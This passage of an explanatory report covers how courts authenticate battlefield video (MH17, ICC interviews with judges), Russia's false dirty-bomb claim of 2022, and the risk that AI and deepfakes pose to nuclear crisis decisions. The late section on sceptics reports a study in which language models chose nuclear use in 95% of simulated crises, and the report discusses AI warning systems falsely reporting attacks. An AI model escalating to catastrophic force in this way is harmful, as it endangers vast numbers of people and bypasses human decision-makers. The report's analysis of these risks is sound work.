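| Zuhres and Torez | The same trailer, further east |
| Snizhne | The launcher off the trailer, driving south towards the launch site |
| Luhansk, early on 18 July | One missile missing |

Experts checked the place, time and authenticity of the images as far as they could. Investigators interviewed some of the people who recorded them and examined their devices where possible. The judges ordered another examination of the Snizhne video and a photograph from Donetsk, and the experts found no sign of manipulation in either.

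Photographs of the missile's smoke trail helped locate the launch. One photographer had taken pictures from a balcony in Torez, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined the camera and its memory card. Nobody identified the person who took two similar pictures in Snizhne. Each set showed only the direction of the launch, but the two lines of sight crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi, near the field the judges identified as the launch site. Investigators used the same method to locate the light over Gaza in 2023. The forensic examination of the Torez camera also made the anonymous pictures more credible.

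### The claims of manipulation

Some of the accused and others claimed outside the courtroom that somebody had tampered with the images and sound recordings. The judges pointed to the range of evidence and how soon much of it had appeared. They thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much "so quickly, effectively and consistently without leaving a single trace".

Pulatov claimed that the separatists had staged their telephone calls to make the enemy think they had a working launcher. The judges called this totally implausible because other evidence, including the videos, showed that the launcher existed and had fired. Phone mast records also showed that the phones of the men escorting the launcher had moved along the same route.

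Pulatov's lawyers argued that the missile was launched from another village, using calculations by Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The judges rejected the calculations because independent experts could not reproduce them. They also noted that evidence the Russian authorities had offered to blame Ukraine had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering. Prosecutors said in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022) that this campaign of manipulation had begun immediately after the crash.

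The judges relied partly on the amount of footage and the speed with which it appeared. Both are weaker signs of authenticity than they were in 2014, because a forger with a video generator can now produce ten clips of one launcher in an afternoon and clone the voices for the calls. The variety of the evidence is still a strong argument, since a forger would also have needed to fake the phone companies' records and satellite images of a scorched field, and to find a separatist fighter willing to describe the launch. Investigators had also recovered a piece of the warhead from the body of a crew member.

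Even this evidence did not show who had ordered the launch or why. The judges convicted three of the men largely because intercepted calls showed what each had done or had the authority to decide. They acquitted Pulatov (District Court of The Hague, *Summary of the day in court*, 2022). He had met the launcher's escort in Snizhne that day, but the judges could not establish what the two men said or whether Pulatov had sent the launcher on.

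### Turning a clip into evidence

The United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the Berkeley Protocol to help investigators collect online material that courts can use. Under the protocol, an investigator who finds a clip on Telegram saves the video file with its web address, caption, account details and time of collection. The investigator then calculates a hash of the file, stores an untouched copy and works only on duplicates. A log records everyone who handles the file and what they do with it.

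The hash lets a court confirm years later that the file has not changed since the investigator saved it, but not whether the video was synthetic to begin with.

The investigator therefore has to verify the content as well, by geolocation, chronolocation and a search for earlier copies, and then look for other evidence of the same event. The investigator's notes should be good enough for someone else to repeat each step and reach the same answer.

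Under the Leiden Guidelines, lawyers should submit the whole recording, with its date, place, author and source where known. If a video is no longer online, they should say where and when they obtained it. The annotated Minab footage that Iran's foreign ministry released would do badly by these standards. A court would want the unmarked original, including anything the ministry left out.

It isn't obvious who qualifies as an expert to explain this work in court. Gillett and Fan point out that open-source investigators have no general accreditation system and usually work in teams, while courts expect one expert to answer for the findings. They propose six criteria for choosing experts and criticise the Berkeley Protocol for covering expert evidence only briefly.

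In early 2021 the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of human rights lawyers, and Bellingcat held a mock hearing under English law to test a real Twitter video of an air strike in Yemen. The defence objected that nobody knew who had filmed it, that it had no metadata, and that someone had spliced two videos together. The judge accepted the investigator as an expert and held that other evidence could establish the video's authenticity. *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (McDermott, Queener and Simon, 2024) lists that evidence as the expert's report, other online material, a doctor's statement and the time of upload, which left too little time for sophisticated alteration.

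In a war-crimes case, a Dutch appeal court found a YouTube video sufficiently reliable partly because someone had uploaded it on or shortly after the day of the events. That was reasonable when altering a video took skill and days of work. The Evin clip was on X 48 minutes after the first strike, so a quick upload no longer rules out a forgery.

### What ICC judges and mock jurors think

McDermott and colleagues, based mainly at Swansea University, interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025. Eleven were then serving on the court, which normally has 18 judges. Nine had heard of deepfakes before the study, and two of the other three learned the word from the study's paperwork. Only one of the 12 thought the court needed new rules on admissibility.

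Most of the judges expected ordinary procedure to deal with fakes. They trusted lawyers not to knowingly submit false material and to challenge anything suspicious from the other side. They did not think a lawyer could get real footage excluded just by calling it a deepfake. "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt," one said. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar line in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia. It dismissed Russia's objection to a photograph because Russia had pointed only to signs of "potential" fakery.

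The judges disagreed about who should prove that a video is real. One put the burden on the party using it. Another thought demanding technical proof for every video would waste time on those the other side did not dispute. The second view is more practical, but it protects a defendant only if the defence has the means to notice a fake.

These interviews may already be out of date, since the last took place two months before Google released Veo 3. During one interview, the researchers reassured a judge that a convincing fake of the kind of video used in such trials would be rather difficult to make, which may have influenced the answers that followed.

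The Swansea team also studied jurors, who do not sit at the ICC but decide serious criminal cases in some national courts. In September 2023 it recorded a mock trial based on the Yemen video and showed the recording to groups of 12 people, who then deliberated. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the juries generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. Deepfakes were not a central concern for the jurors, who worried more that the person who had filmed the strike could not testify. They spent most of their time on whether the evidence proved the defendant guilty.

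*Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* (McDermott Rees and Hausknecht, 2026) reports that judges and mock jurors wanted corroboration, cared who the source was and relied on experts. But the jurors saw only a genuine video, which an expert vouched for. The exercise therefore does not show whether they would have caught a fake, or wrongly rejected the real video if a defence expert had called it AI-generated.

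### Corroboration or forensic standards

Lawyers disagree about whether this flexible approach can cope with synthetic video. Quick argues in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the court has improved its collection of digital evidence much faster than its methods for authenticating it. OTPLink, the prosecutor's online submission system, received more than 400,000 files between May 2023 and October 2024. Checking each file for an hour would take one person over 200 years of full-time work.

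Quick wants the ICC to expect a record of how each file was collected, including the source device, the time, the tools, the investigator's name and a hash. Judges would give a video more weight if its record was complete, and investigators who could not follow the procedure would explain why. Some tests of this kind would catch frauds that viewers miss. In 2014 millions of people watched a video of a boy rescuing a girl under fire in Syria. Counsel's *Can't believe your eyes* recounts that a professional film crew had made it in Malta, and the original file might have revealed the location. The same check would not expose a scene staged in the town where it supposedly took place.

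McDermott, Queener and Simon fear that such expectations would work against victims. Police forces and armies can produce complete technical records, and judges tend to believe them. A survivor who received a clip through WhatsApp has neither advantage. If courts come to expect complete records, they may distrust genuine videos that lack them. This is known as the "reverse CSI effect", after the television series about forensic scientists. Two of the three authors have long encouraged investigators to use technical tools for preserving evidence, so they object only to making such records a condition of belief.

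The two sides are closer than they appear, because Quick would still admit a phone video without metadata. But Quick goes too far in arguing that such a video has no probative value if nobody can trace its history, on the grounds that the court cannot tell what it shows, where or when. Bellingcat established the place and approximate time of the Minab videos from buildings and shadows, without relying on metadata.

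Corroboration is weaker evidence when forgers can anticipate what investigators will check. Suppose judges give an anonymous clip a 60% chance of being genuine. If 95% of genuine clips and only 5% of fakes match the claimed location, a match raises that chance to about 97%. If forgers start from photographs of the right street, so that fakes match as often as genuine clips, a match leaves the chance at 60%.

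A court can ignore that problem when a clip only illustrates what witnesses and fragments have already proved, but not when the clip is the only evidence on the disputed point, such as which soldier fired. Judges should then insist on the original file or the person who filmed it. Professional investigators can easily keep the record that Quick wants, and courts have good reason to expect it from them. Demanding it from bystanders would mainly punish them for being unprepared.

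### The cost of checking for the defence

Any system that relies on the other side to object needs a defence capable of doing so. De Arcos Tejerizo (2023) warns in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* that the expertise needed to examine digital material may widen the gap between prosecution and defence. One ICC judge imagined the app eyeWitness to Atrocities receiving 15,000 videos and its staff sending 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would want to see the rest, but the prosecution would not have them, and the defence might lack the resources to watch them all even if it got them.

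Apps and human rights groups mostly focus on evidence of crimes, so they are less likely to collect evidence that clears a suspect. Two of the judges pointed out that digital evidence can help defendants, but somebody has to find it and pay an expert to explain it. The MH17 defence obtained a report from an American agency, but the judges gave it little weight because the agency mostly repeated Almaz-Antey's conclusions without doing its own investigation.

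If the defence can't pay for an expert, a fake may go unchallenged and judges may never examine it closely. The ICC could reduce that risk by appointing an independent expert whenever a conviction might depend on a single video. The MH17 judges did something similar when they ordered further examination of the launcher images.

### Has a war-crimes court found an AI-generated video?

No war-crimes court is known to have ruled that a video before it was AI-generated. In their review, Jenkins and colleagues had not yet found examples of the liar's dividend, where people exploit the existence of fakes to dismiss real evidence, in trials for mass atrocities. Defendants had tried this without success in other cases, including the trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

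The recent judgments are weak evidence that courts can spot AI video, because they concern events of 2014 or earlier, when nobody could generate a realistic video from a description. One of the ICC judges made the same point about the Timbuktu phone videos and expected colleagues to be much more demanding with footage from Ukraine. The closest thing to a ruling on AI video is the MH17 judges' finding about Russia's forged evidence, which did not involve AI.

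### Years in court, hours for a leader

| Case | Events | Trial judgment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MH17 | July 2014 | November 2022 | 8 years 4 months |
| Al Hassan | April 2012 to January 2013 | June 2024 | More than 11 years |
| Yekatom and Ngaïssona | 2012 to 2014 | July 2025 | More than 10 years |
| Abd-Al-Rahman | 2003 to 2004 | October 2025 | More than 21 years |

Proceedings can continue after the judgment. The International Criminal Court (2026) issued its order on reparations for Al Hassan's victims on 28 April 2026, 22 months after convicting him. At the pace of earlier trials, a case using a clip filmed in Iran in 2026 would reach a verdict between 2034 and the late 2040s.

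Governments responded to MH17 long before the court ruled. On 18 July 2014, the day after the crash, President Barack Obama said that the missile had come from separatist territory. The European Union agreed on broad economic sanctions against Russia on 29 July. The court's verdict, 3,045 days after the crash, confirmed what Obama had said about the launch area. Leaders also can't apply a court's standard of proof. A president who is 80% sure that an attack is under way may have to put forces on alert, even though a judge with the same confidence in a defendant's guilt must acquit.

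Trials still depend on what people save in the first days. A contributor to ICC Forum's *The Cyber Evidence Question* pointed out that investigators often reach a scene weeks, months or years later. By then the person who filmed may have fled, sold the phone or deleted the post. Mnemonic, a non-profit archive, saved more than 500,000 videos within eight weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Quick. While Bashar al-Assad's government was in power, the United Nations body that collects evidence on Syria could not enter the country, so it relied on digital material and help from others.

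Physical evidence needs the same care. No independent person recorded where the fragments lay at al-Ahli hospital or at Minab. A rescuer at the Minab school could have used an ordinary phone to photograph each missile part on the ground, with the painted walls in the frame, and noted who took it away. A court could still use those pictures and notes in ten years.

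## Russia's dirty-bomb claim of 2022 and the risk of nuclear escalation

In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to explode a dirty bomb, a conventional bomb laced with radioactive material, on its own territory and blame Moscow. Western leaders had a few hours to respond. The claim was false and the pictures offered as evidence were old, but Russia was losing ground and had nuclear weapons, and officials in Washington feared that it was preparing an excuse to use them.

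### Six days in October

Russian state media had already used claims of a Ukrainian dirty bomb to justify the invasion after Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant in February 2022, according to DFRLab's *Kremlin media used claims of Ukraine creating a dirty bomb* (2022). By October, Ukraine had retaken much of the Kharkiv region, and its advance in the south threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian soldiers on the west bank of the Dnipro river. *Six Days in October*, by Lachlan MacKenzie of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the events that followed.

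On Sunday 23 October, apparently at 8 a.m., the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published a story about Ukraine's alleged plans to use a dirty bomb, according to Ukrinform's *Russian media, officials spreading disinformation about Ukraine's plans to use 'dirty bomb'* (2022). Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, then telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. The same day, the American, British and French foreign ministers rejected the allegations as "transparently false" in a statement published by the UK government, *Rejecting Russia's false allegations about Ukraine* (2022). They said the world would see through any attempt to use the allegations as a pretext for escalation.

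On Monday the chief of Russia's general staff telephoned his American and British counterparts. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build a dirty bomb and that the work was in its "final stage", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). Russia's defence ministry also said its forces were preparing to operate in contaminated territory. Hennigan (2022) reported in Time that these steps had raised new fears in Washington.

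When a reporter asked Biden on Tuesday about a possible Russian dirty bomb, he said that using a tactical nuclear weapon would be an "incredibly serious mistake", but admitted that he did not know whether Russia was planning to stage an attack itself. On Wednesday Putin repeated Russia's claim and oversaw the country's annual nuclear exercise, which included long-range missile launches. Shoigu called the Indian and Chinese defence ministers, and India's told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. On Thursday Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense for Russia. On Friday 28 October a Russian diplomat at the United Nations gave the last explicit warning of an imminent attack. The campaign then stopped abruptly, though some officials kept up the accusation in a milder form. Russia's ambassador in Washington was still repeating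 it on 8 November, according to Bunn (2022), in *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated*.

### Where the pictures came from

Kirillov illustrated his briefing with slides, and Russia's foreign ministry posted some of the pictures on Twitter. Investigators traced them within days:

| What Russia presented | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Material for a Ukrainian dirty bomb | Bags of smoke detectors in Slovenia |
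| A nuclear institute in Kharkiv | The control room of a reactor near St Petersburg |
| A Ukrainian research reactor | The Beloyarsk nuclear power station in Russia |
| Another Ukrainian research reactor | A nuclear fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia |
| Panic among citizens after an attack | New York on 11 September 2001 |
| A chemical attack in Syria | A scene from a Russian-funded film |

Some of the images were easy to trace. For *Russia's false case for a dirty bomb in Ukraine* (2022), DW ran an image search on the supposed Kharkiv control room, and the first result was the same picture on the website of Russia's state nuclear company. The bags in the main photograph were marked with the Slovenian word "RADIOAKTIVNO". Slovenia's nuclear waste agency said it had taken the picture in 2010 for use in presentations, according to the Slovenian government's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is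 stored safely* (2022). Vice's *Russia Accused Ukraine of Making a Dirty Bomb Using Images From Movies* (2022) dated it to a 2014 training exercise, but the agency's date is more reliable because the agency took the photograph. The Insider's *Russian Defense Ministry passes off Russian R&D photos* credits Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, and the investigator Benjamin Strick with tracing other slides.

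Every picture in the table is a real photograph or film still of something else. Drollette (2026) writes in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* that Putin used deepfakes to promote the allegations, but none of these fact-checks supports that.

A forger could now use an image generator to fake a photo of a laboratory with bags labeled in correct Ukrainian, and someone would then have to visit the alleged site to disprove the claim.

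### What the inspectors could rule out

Ukraine asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, to inspect the sites. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency planned to visit two sites but inspected three, all of which Russia had mentioned. IAEA (2022) announced on 3 November that its inspectors had received unfettered access and had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples for laboratory analysis. The agency had inspected one of the sites a month before Russia made its claim and had found nothing undeclared there either. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) reported that the agency's governing board passed a resolution on 17 November welcoming the findings.

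The inspectors could test the allegation because Russia had named places and Ukraine opened them to inspection. They could not show that no dirty bomb existed anywhere in Ukraine, because a bomb-maker doesn't need uranium or plutonium. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, said on Twitter that some hospital radiation sources would work best. The visits disproved Russia's story about three sites, which was the only evidence Russia had offered apart from the pictures.

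| | The dirty-bomb claim |
|---|---|
| Event | None |
| First public claim | 23 October 2022, apparently 8 a.m., RIA Novosti |
| Leaders' main decision | 23 October: the United States, Britain and France reject the claim; they respond almost entirely with statements and diplomacy |
| A government privately learns the truth | Ukraine knew from the start; nobody has established what Russia's leaders believed |
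| First reliable public finding | 25 October at the latest for the Slovenian photograph; 3 November for the three sites |

Verifying the sites took 11 days, and Russia's urgent warnings had stopped six days before it was finished. The foreign ministers gave no evidence when they rejected the claim on the first day, but they could rely on their intelligence services, Russia's record, and how little Ukraine had to gain by contaminating its own land while it was advancing.

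### How close the claim came to causing a war

Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar of nuclear policy, argues that the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists 2026; Drollette). In her account, Russia's army was near collapse in Ukraine, which put Putin's rule at risk, so he began to talk about using a tactical nuclear weapon and needed a justification, which an alleged Ukrainian dirty bomb would supply. The threat would also intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russia withdrew between 20,000 and 30,000 troops across the Dnipro. The United States had promised a "very significant response" if Russia used a nuclear weapon, and that response could have led to a war between Russia and NATO.

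Western governments took the danger seriously. They had intercepted Russian military conversations about nuclear use and were urgently planning for a strike. MacKenzie lists five possible motives for the claim: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a sincere fear of a Ukrainian bomb, a wish to frighten Russians into supporting the war, and distraction. He thinks preparation and sincere fear fit much of the evidence. He finds a veiled threat less likely, partly because American officials saw no unusual movements of Russia's nuclear forces.

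That last observation also weakens the case that Russia was preparing to use a weapon, because a state that intends to use one needs to move it even more than a state that wants to frighten people. Russia might have hidden the movements, or never reached that stage. The timing doesn't fit Sinovets's account perfectly either, since the urgent warnings ended 12 days before Russia finished leaving Kherson city. Other analysts suggested less alarming motives. The Institute for the Study of War (2022) thought Shoigu wanted to slow Western military aid, and analysts quoted in SpaceWar's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) suspected intimidation or distraction.

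The crisis was probably dangerous, although no Western government is known to have believed the pictures. Leaders worried about why Russia was making the claim, and identifying the objects in one photograph as smoke detectors did not explain Russia's motive. The United States avoided bomber patrols and nuclear alerts, which Russian leaders might have taken as confirmation of an attack if they sincerely feared one. It also encouraged India and China to publicly oppose nuclear use, and American officials later said this had helped to deter Putin.

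### Announcing a fake before it appears

Eight months earlier, the United States had made a similar accusation against Russia. On 3 February 2022 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack on Russian territory or Russian speakers (DW, *US alleges Russian plot to fabricate Ukraine attack*, 2022). The film would show corpses, actors playing mourners, and military equipment made to look Western. Officials told newspapers that Russia had already found the corpses and recruited the actors (The Week, *U.S. details elaborate Russian plan to produce video of fake Ukrainian attack*). Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, hoped that publishing the plan would deter Russia from carrying it out (Michigan Public, *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine*, 2022). Neither man offered evidence, according to SpaceWar.

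Better evidence of staging came from outside the government. On 18 February Denis Pushilin, who led the Russia-backed separatists in Donetsk, announced on video that Ukraine was about to attack and that he was evacuating civilians to Russia "today, on February 18". Metadata preserved by Telegram showed that he had recorded the video on 16 February, and another separatist leader's video had the same recording date. Bellingcat reported this first, and Axios' *Metadata shows pro-Russian separatists filmed evacuation video days earlier* (2022) and RFE/RL's *Videos By Russia-Backed Separatists In Eastern Ukraine Calling For 'Emergency' Evacuation* confirmed it.

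Anyone can alter a date in a file, so metadata is usually weak evidence when it helps the person who supplies it. Here it incriminated the separatists, who had posted the files on their own channels and had no reason to make them look older. The metadata showed that Pushilin had prepared an "emergency" announcement two days ahead and lied about the date, but not whether Ukraine was planning an attack.

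The separatists also released a video of supposed Polish-speaking saboteurs attacking a chlorine tank. Bellingcat debunked it and another clip two days before the invasion, according to its *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023). Experts concluded that someone had used cadavers to fake a bombing, according to Counter-IED Report's *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’*. The cadavers matched one detail of the American warning, but the faked bombing was not the elaborate film that Kirby had described.

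Advance disclosure changes what people believe before they see a video. Suppose a European minister sees a 30% chance that a video of a Ukrainian atrocity was staged, and that Washington is four times as likely to warn of a fake before a staged video as before a real one. The warning raises the minister's estimate to 63%. That higher estimate would have helped keep allies together in the hours when investigators were still checking the video. Advance disclosure did not stop the invasion, which began on 24 February.

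The drawbacks of disclosure are harder to see. It may show the enemy how the information was obtained. If no video appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the warning worked or was wrong. Many people remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so a warning without proof persuaded mainly those who already trusted Washington.

In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of planning to stage an attack and blame Russia for it. The United States had made a similar accusation against Russia in February. A government that intends to commit an atrocity could misuse this kind of warning by falsely claiming that its enemy is about to fake one. When outsiders checked the two warnings, the staged incidents of February supported the American account, while inspectors found no evidence for Russia's claim at the sites it had named. A government that can't show its source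 can still make its warning more useful by giving details that others can test later.

### How missile warning works

The October claim concerned a bomb that might arrive by lorry, which missile-warning systems would not detect because they are designed to detect launches. American satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after it ignites, and ground radars then search for the missile itself. The two methods depend on different physics, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other.

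Radar confirmation comes later because the Earth is round. A ground radar can detect an object 1,000 km up only if it is within about 3,400 km, so a missile fired from another continent spends part of its flight below the radar's horizon. The United States therefore has warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain as well as on its own coasts.

The window for both warning and decision has traditionally been roughly 15 to 30 minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre at lower altitudes, could cut it to less than ten minutes. Satellites should still detect the rocket launch. Radar confirmation is affected most, because a low-flying weapon appears over the horizon much later.

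On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he decided before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alerts. Pakistan's commanders reasoned similarly in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a single missile.

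The United States had its own false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a missile warning computer. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. Having two sensors protects against an error in one of them, but not against an error in the computer that displays data from both.

### Lin's scenarios and Dumbacher's warning

In 2026 Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, set out three hypothetical crises in which AI could make nuclear war more likely: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe that a NATO exercise sets off (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026)). He expects AI to raise the danger in the same way in each. Synthetic videos, invented eyewitnesses and manipulated satellite data produce a stream of plausible leads, and analysts fall behind because they must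 treat each one as possibly important. False material then shapes the first assessments and leaders' briefings, and leaders decide in less time and with less careful thought, according to the extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026).

If 200 plausible reports arrive in an hour and each takes 15 minutes to dismiss, dismissing them all takes 50 hours of analysts' work. They would be even harder to dismiss during a NATO exercise, because troops and launchers really would be moving. A fabricated clip of warheads leaving a depot might then match genuine satellite images of the same roads.

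Lin's earlier article, Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes three other dangers, none of which needs a fake video:

- AI helps one country find another's missile submarines. Since the submarines might no longer survive to retaliate, the first country has more reason to try a disarming strike.
- A country gives AI the job of combining all its warning data. Faced with the 1979 training tape, the AI would almost certainly report an attack, because the tape contained everything a real attack would produce.
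- A country lets AI attack satellites in a conventional war. If the enemy also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may think a nuclear attack is coming.

The second case is serious but has a remedy. The officers in 1979 looked beyond the combined display, and a system that could query each sensor directly might do the same. It would need that access from the start, and people would have to be willing to doubt its answer.

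Erin Dumbacher warned in Foreign Affairs in December 2025 that a deepfake could convince a leader that an enemy's first strike has begun, or that an AI intelligence system could wrongly report a mobilisation or a dirty-bomb attack (extract in QOSHE, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, 2025). Her precedents are the fake surrender video of Zelenskyy and a 2023 deepfake in which Putin seemed to interrupt state television to declare full mobilisation. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, she wants humans to keep control of early-warning systems and fears that even a few minutes of false information could have irreversible consequences.

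A deepfake of a first strike would have trouble getting past the warning procedures in the United States or Russia, because satellites would detect a real launch and a duty officer could confirm within minutes that they had detected none. Most nuclear-armed states have no warning satellites of their own, so their leaders would have less evidence to check the video against. A false report of a mobilisation is more plausible in every country, because analysts piece together a mobilisation from photographs, intercepted calls and reports of trains, and a forger can imitate all of these.

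### How a fake could affect a warning it never enters

A video on Telegram cannot trigger a missile-warning computer. To make the system register a false attack, an enemy would have to break into it and supply data consistent across all its sensors. Generative AI might help produce the data, but getting access is harder. Mishra, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, raises the intermediate case of deepfakes in classified intelligence feeds, which leaders tend to trust more than social media.

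A fake can also matter without entering any official system, because it changes how a leader interprets a real alarm. Suppose a satellite alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. A leader who thinks the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 should raise it to about 1% after the alarm. If weeks of crisis, some of it invented, have already raised that starting estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to 50%. If the leader then waits for a radar check that would miss only one real attack in a hundred, and the radars detect nothing, the estimate falls back to about 1%.

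One video is unlikely to make a leader a hundred times more afraid of an attack, but a real crisis can. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were already very tense.

Fakes that influence a public or an ally work more slowly. Mishra points to the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019, when leaders used Twitter to rally support and then felt compelled to manage the expectations they had raised. Far more false footage circulated during their crisis of May 2025, but there is little evidence that it changed a military decision. An ally can make a state's position harder by demanding a response or refusing to take part in one. The American warning of February 2022 and Shoigu's calls in October were both aimed at other governments.

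### The sceptics' case

An AI Frontiers article argues that worry about AI launching nuclear weapons is misplaced. Researchers at King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but no real leader would let a model make that decision. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the article, this was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered anything else. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions.

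Lin agrees that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, likewise sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal decision procedures. He worries more about AI in the ordinary intelligence systems around those procedures, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

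These arguments do not cover the risk of deception. According to AI Frontiers, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and a promise to keep a human in charge does not protect against a fake meant to deceive that human. The strongest reason to doubt Dumbacher's first scenario is that no known nuclear alarm has come from a fake video, and Trump, by his own account, called a general when he saw a carrier burning. However, planners in a NATO exercise reportedly trusted a fabricated video over verified reports. Lin also thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin with a sudden strike, and that path gives fakes the most time to mislead leaders.

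### Safeguards

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It has always carried written messages, so a cloned voice would be useless on it. But a hotline only helps if governments use it and tell the truth. India did not use its military hotline with Pakistan after accidentally launching a missile into Pakistani territory in March 2022. That October, Russia's defence minister used real telephone calls to spread the false claim that Ukraine was planning to use a dirty bomb.

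The same limit applies to authenticating leaders' messages. Two governments could exchange cryptographic keys in advance and sign every statement about the use of force, so that a fake launch announcement would lack a signature. Mishra reports that such a fake is one of the things that keep Hany Farid awake at night. Signing would not have helped with Shoigu's warning, because nobody doubted that it came from him. The system would also require leaders who like to announce policy on social media to accept that unsigned posts don't count.

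More decision time would reduce the danger whatever caused the false alarm. Shanahan contrasts decisions made within minutes, when a state plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones land, with those that leaders can consider for days or weeks. A state can wait if its submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate. It would lose that assurance if AI made submarines easy to find, which is the first danger Lin describes. AI Frontiers recommends limits on hypersonic weapons, also to preserve decision time. An agreement to restrict AI itself would be harder to enforce, and Lin doubts that even very intrusive inspections could verify one.

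Governments can adopt other measures on their own. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and wants teams to attack the AI systems in exercises to find weaknesses. MacKenzie recommends a planning group that prepares for ambiguous threats as well as nuclear use.

A rule against acting on video alone would be the least burdensome option. Leaders could still raise an alert or call an ally after seeing a clip, but they would not use force until another kind of evidence, such as radar, a report from their own units or an inspection, supported it. The rule would do little in a case like October 2022, where nobody relied on the pictures. It would be most useful when a video shows an attack in a third country and the public is demanding an answer. But then the other evidence may take days to arrive, and a leader who waits may let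 a real attacker escape.
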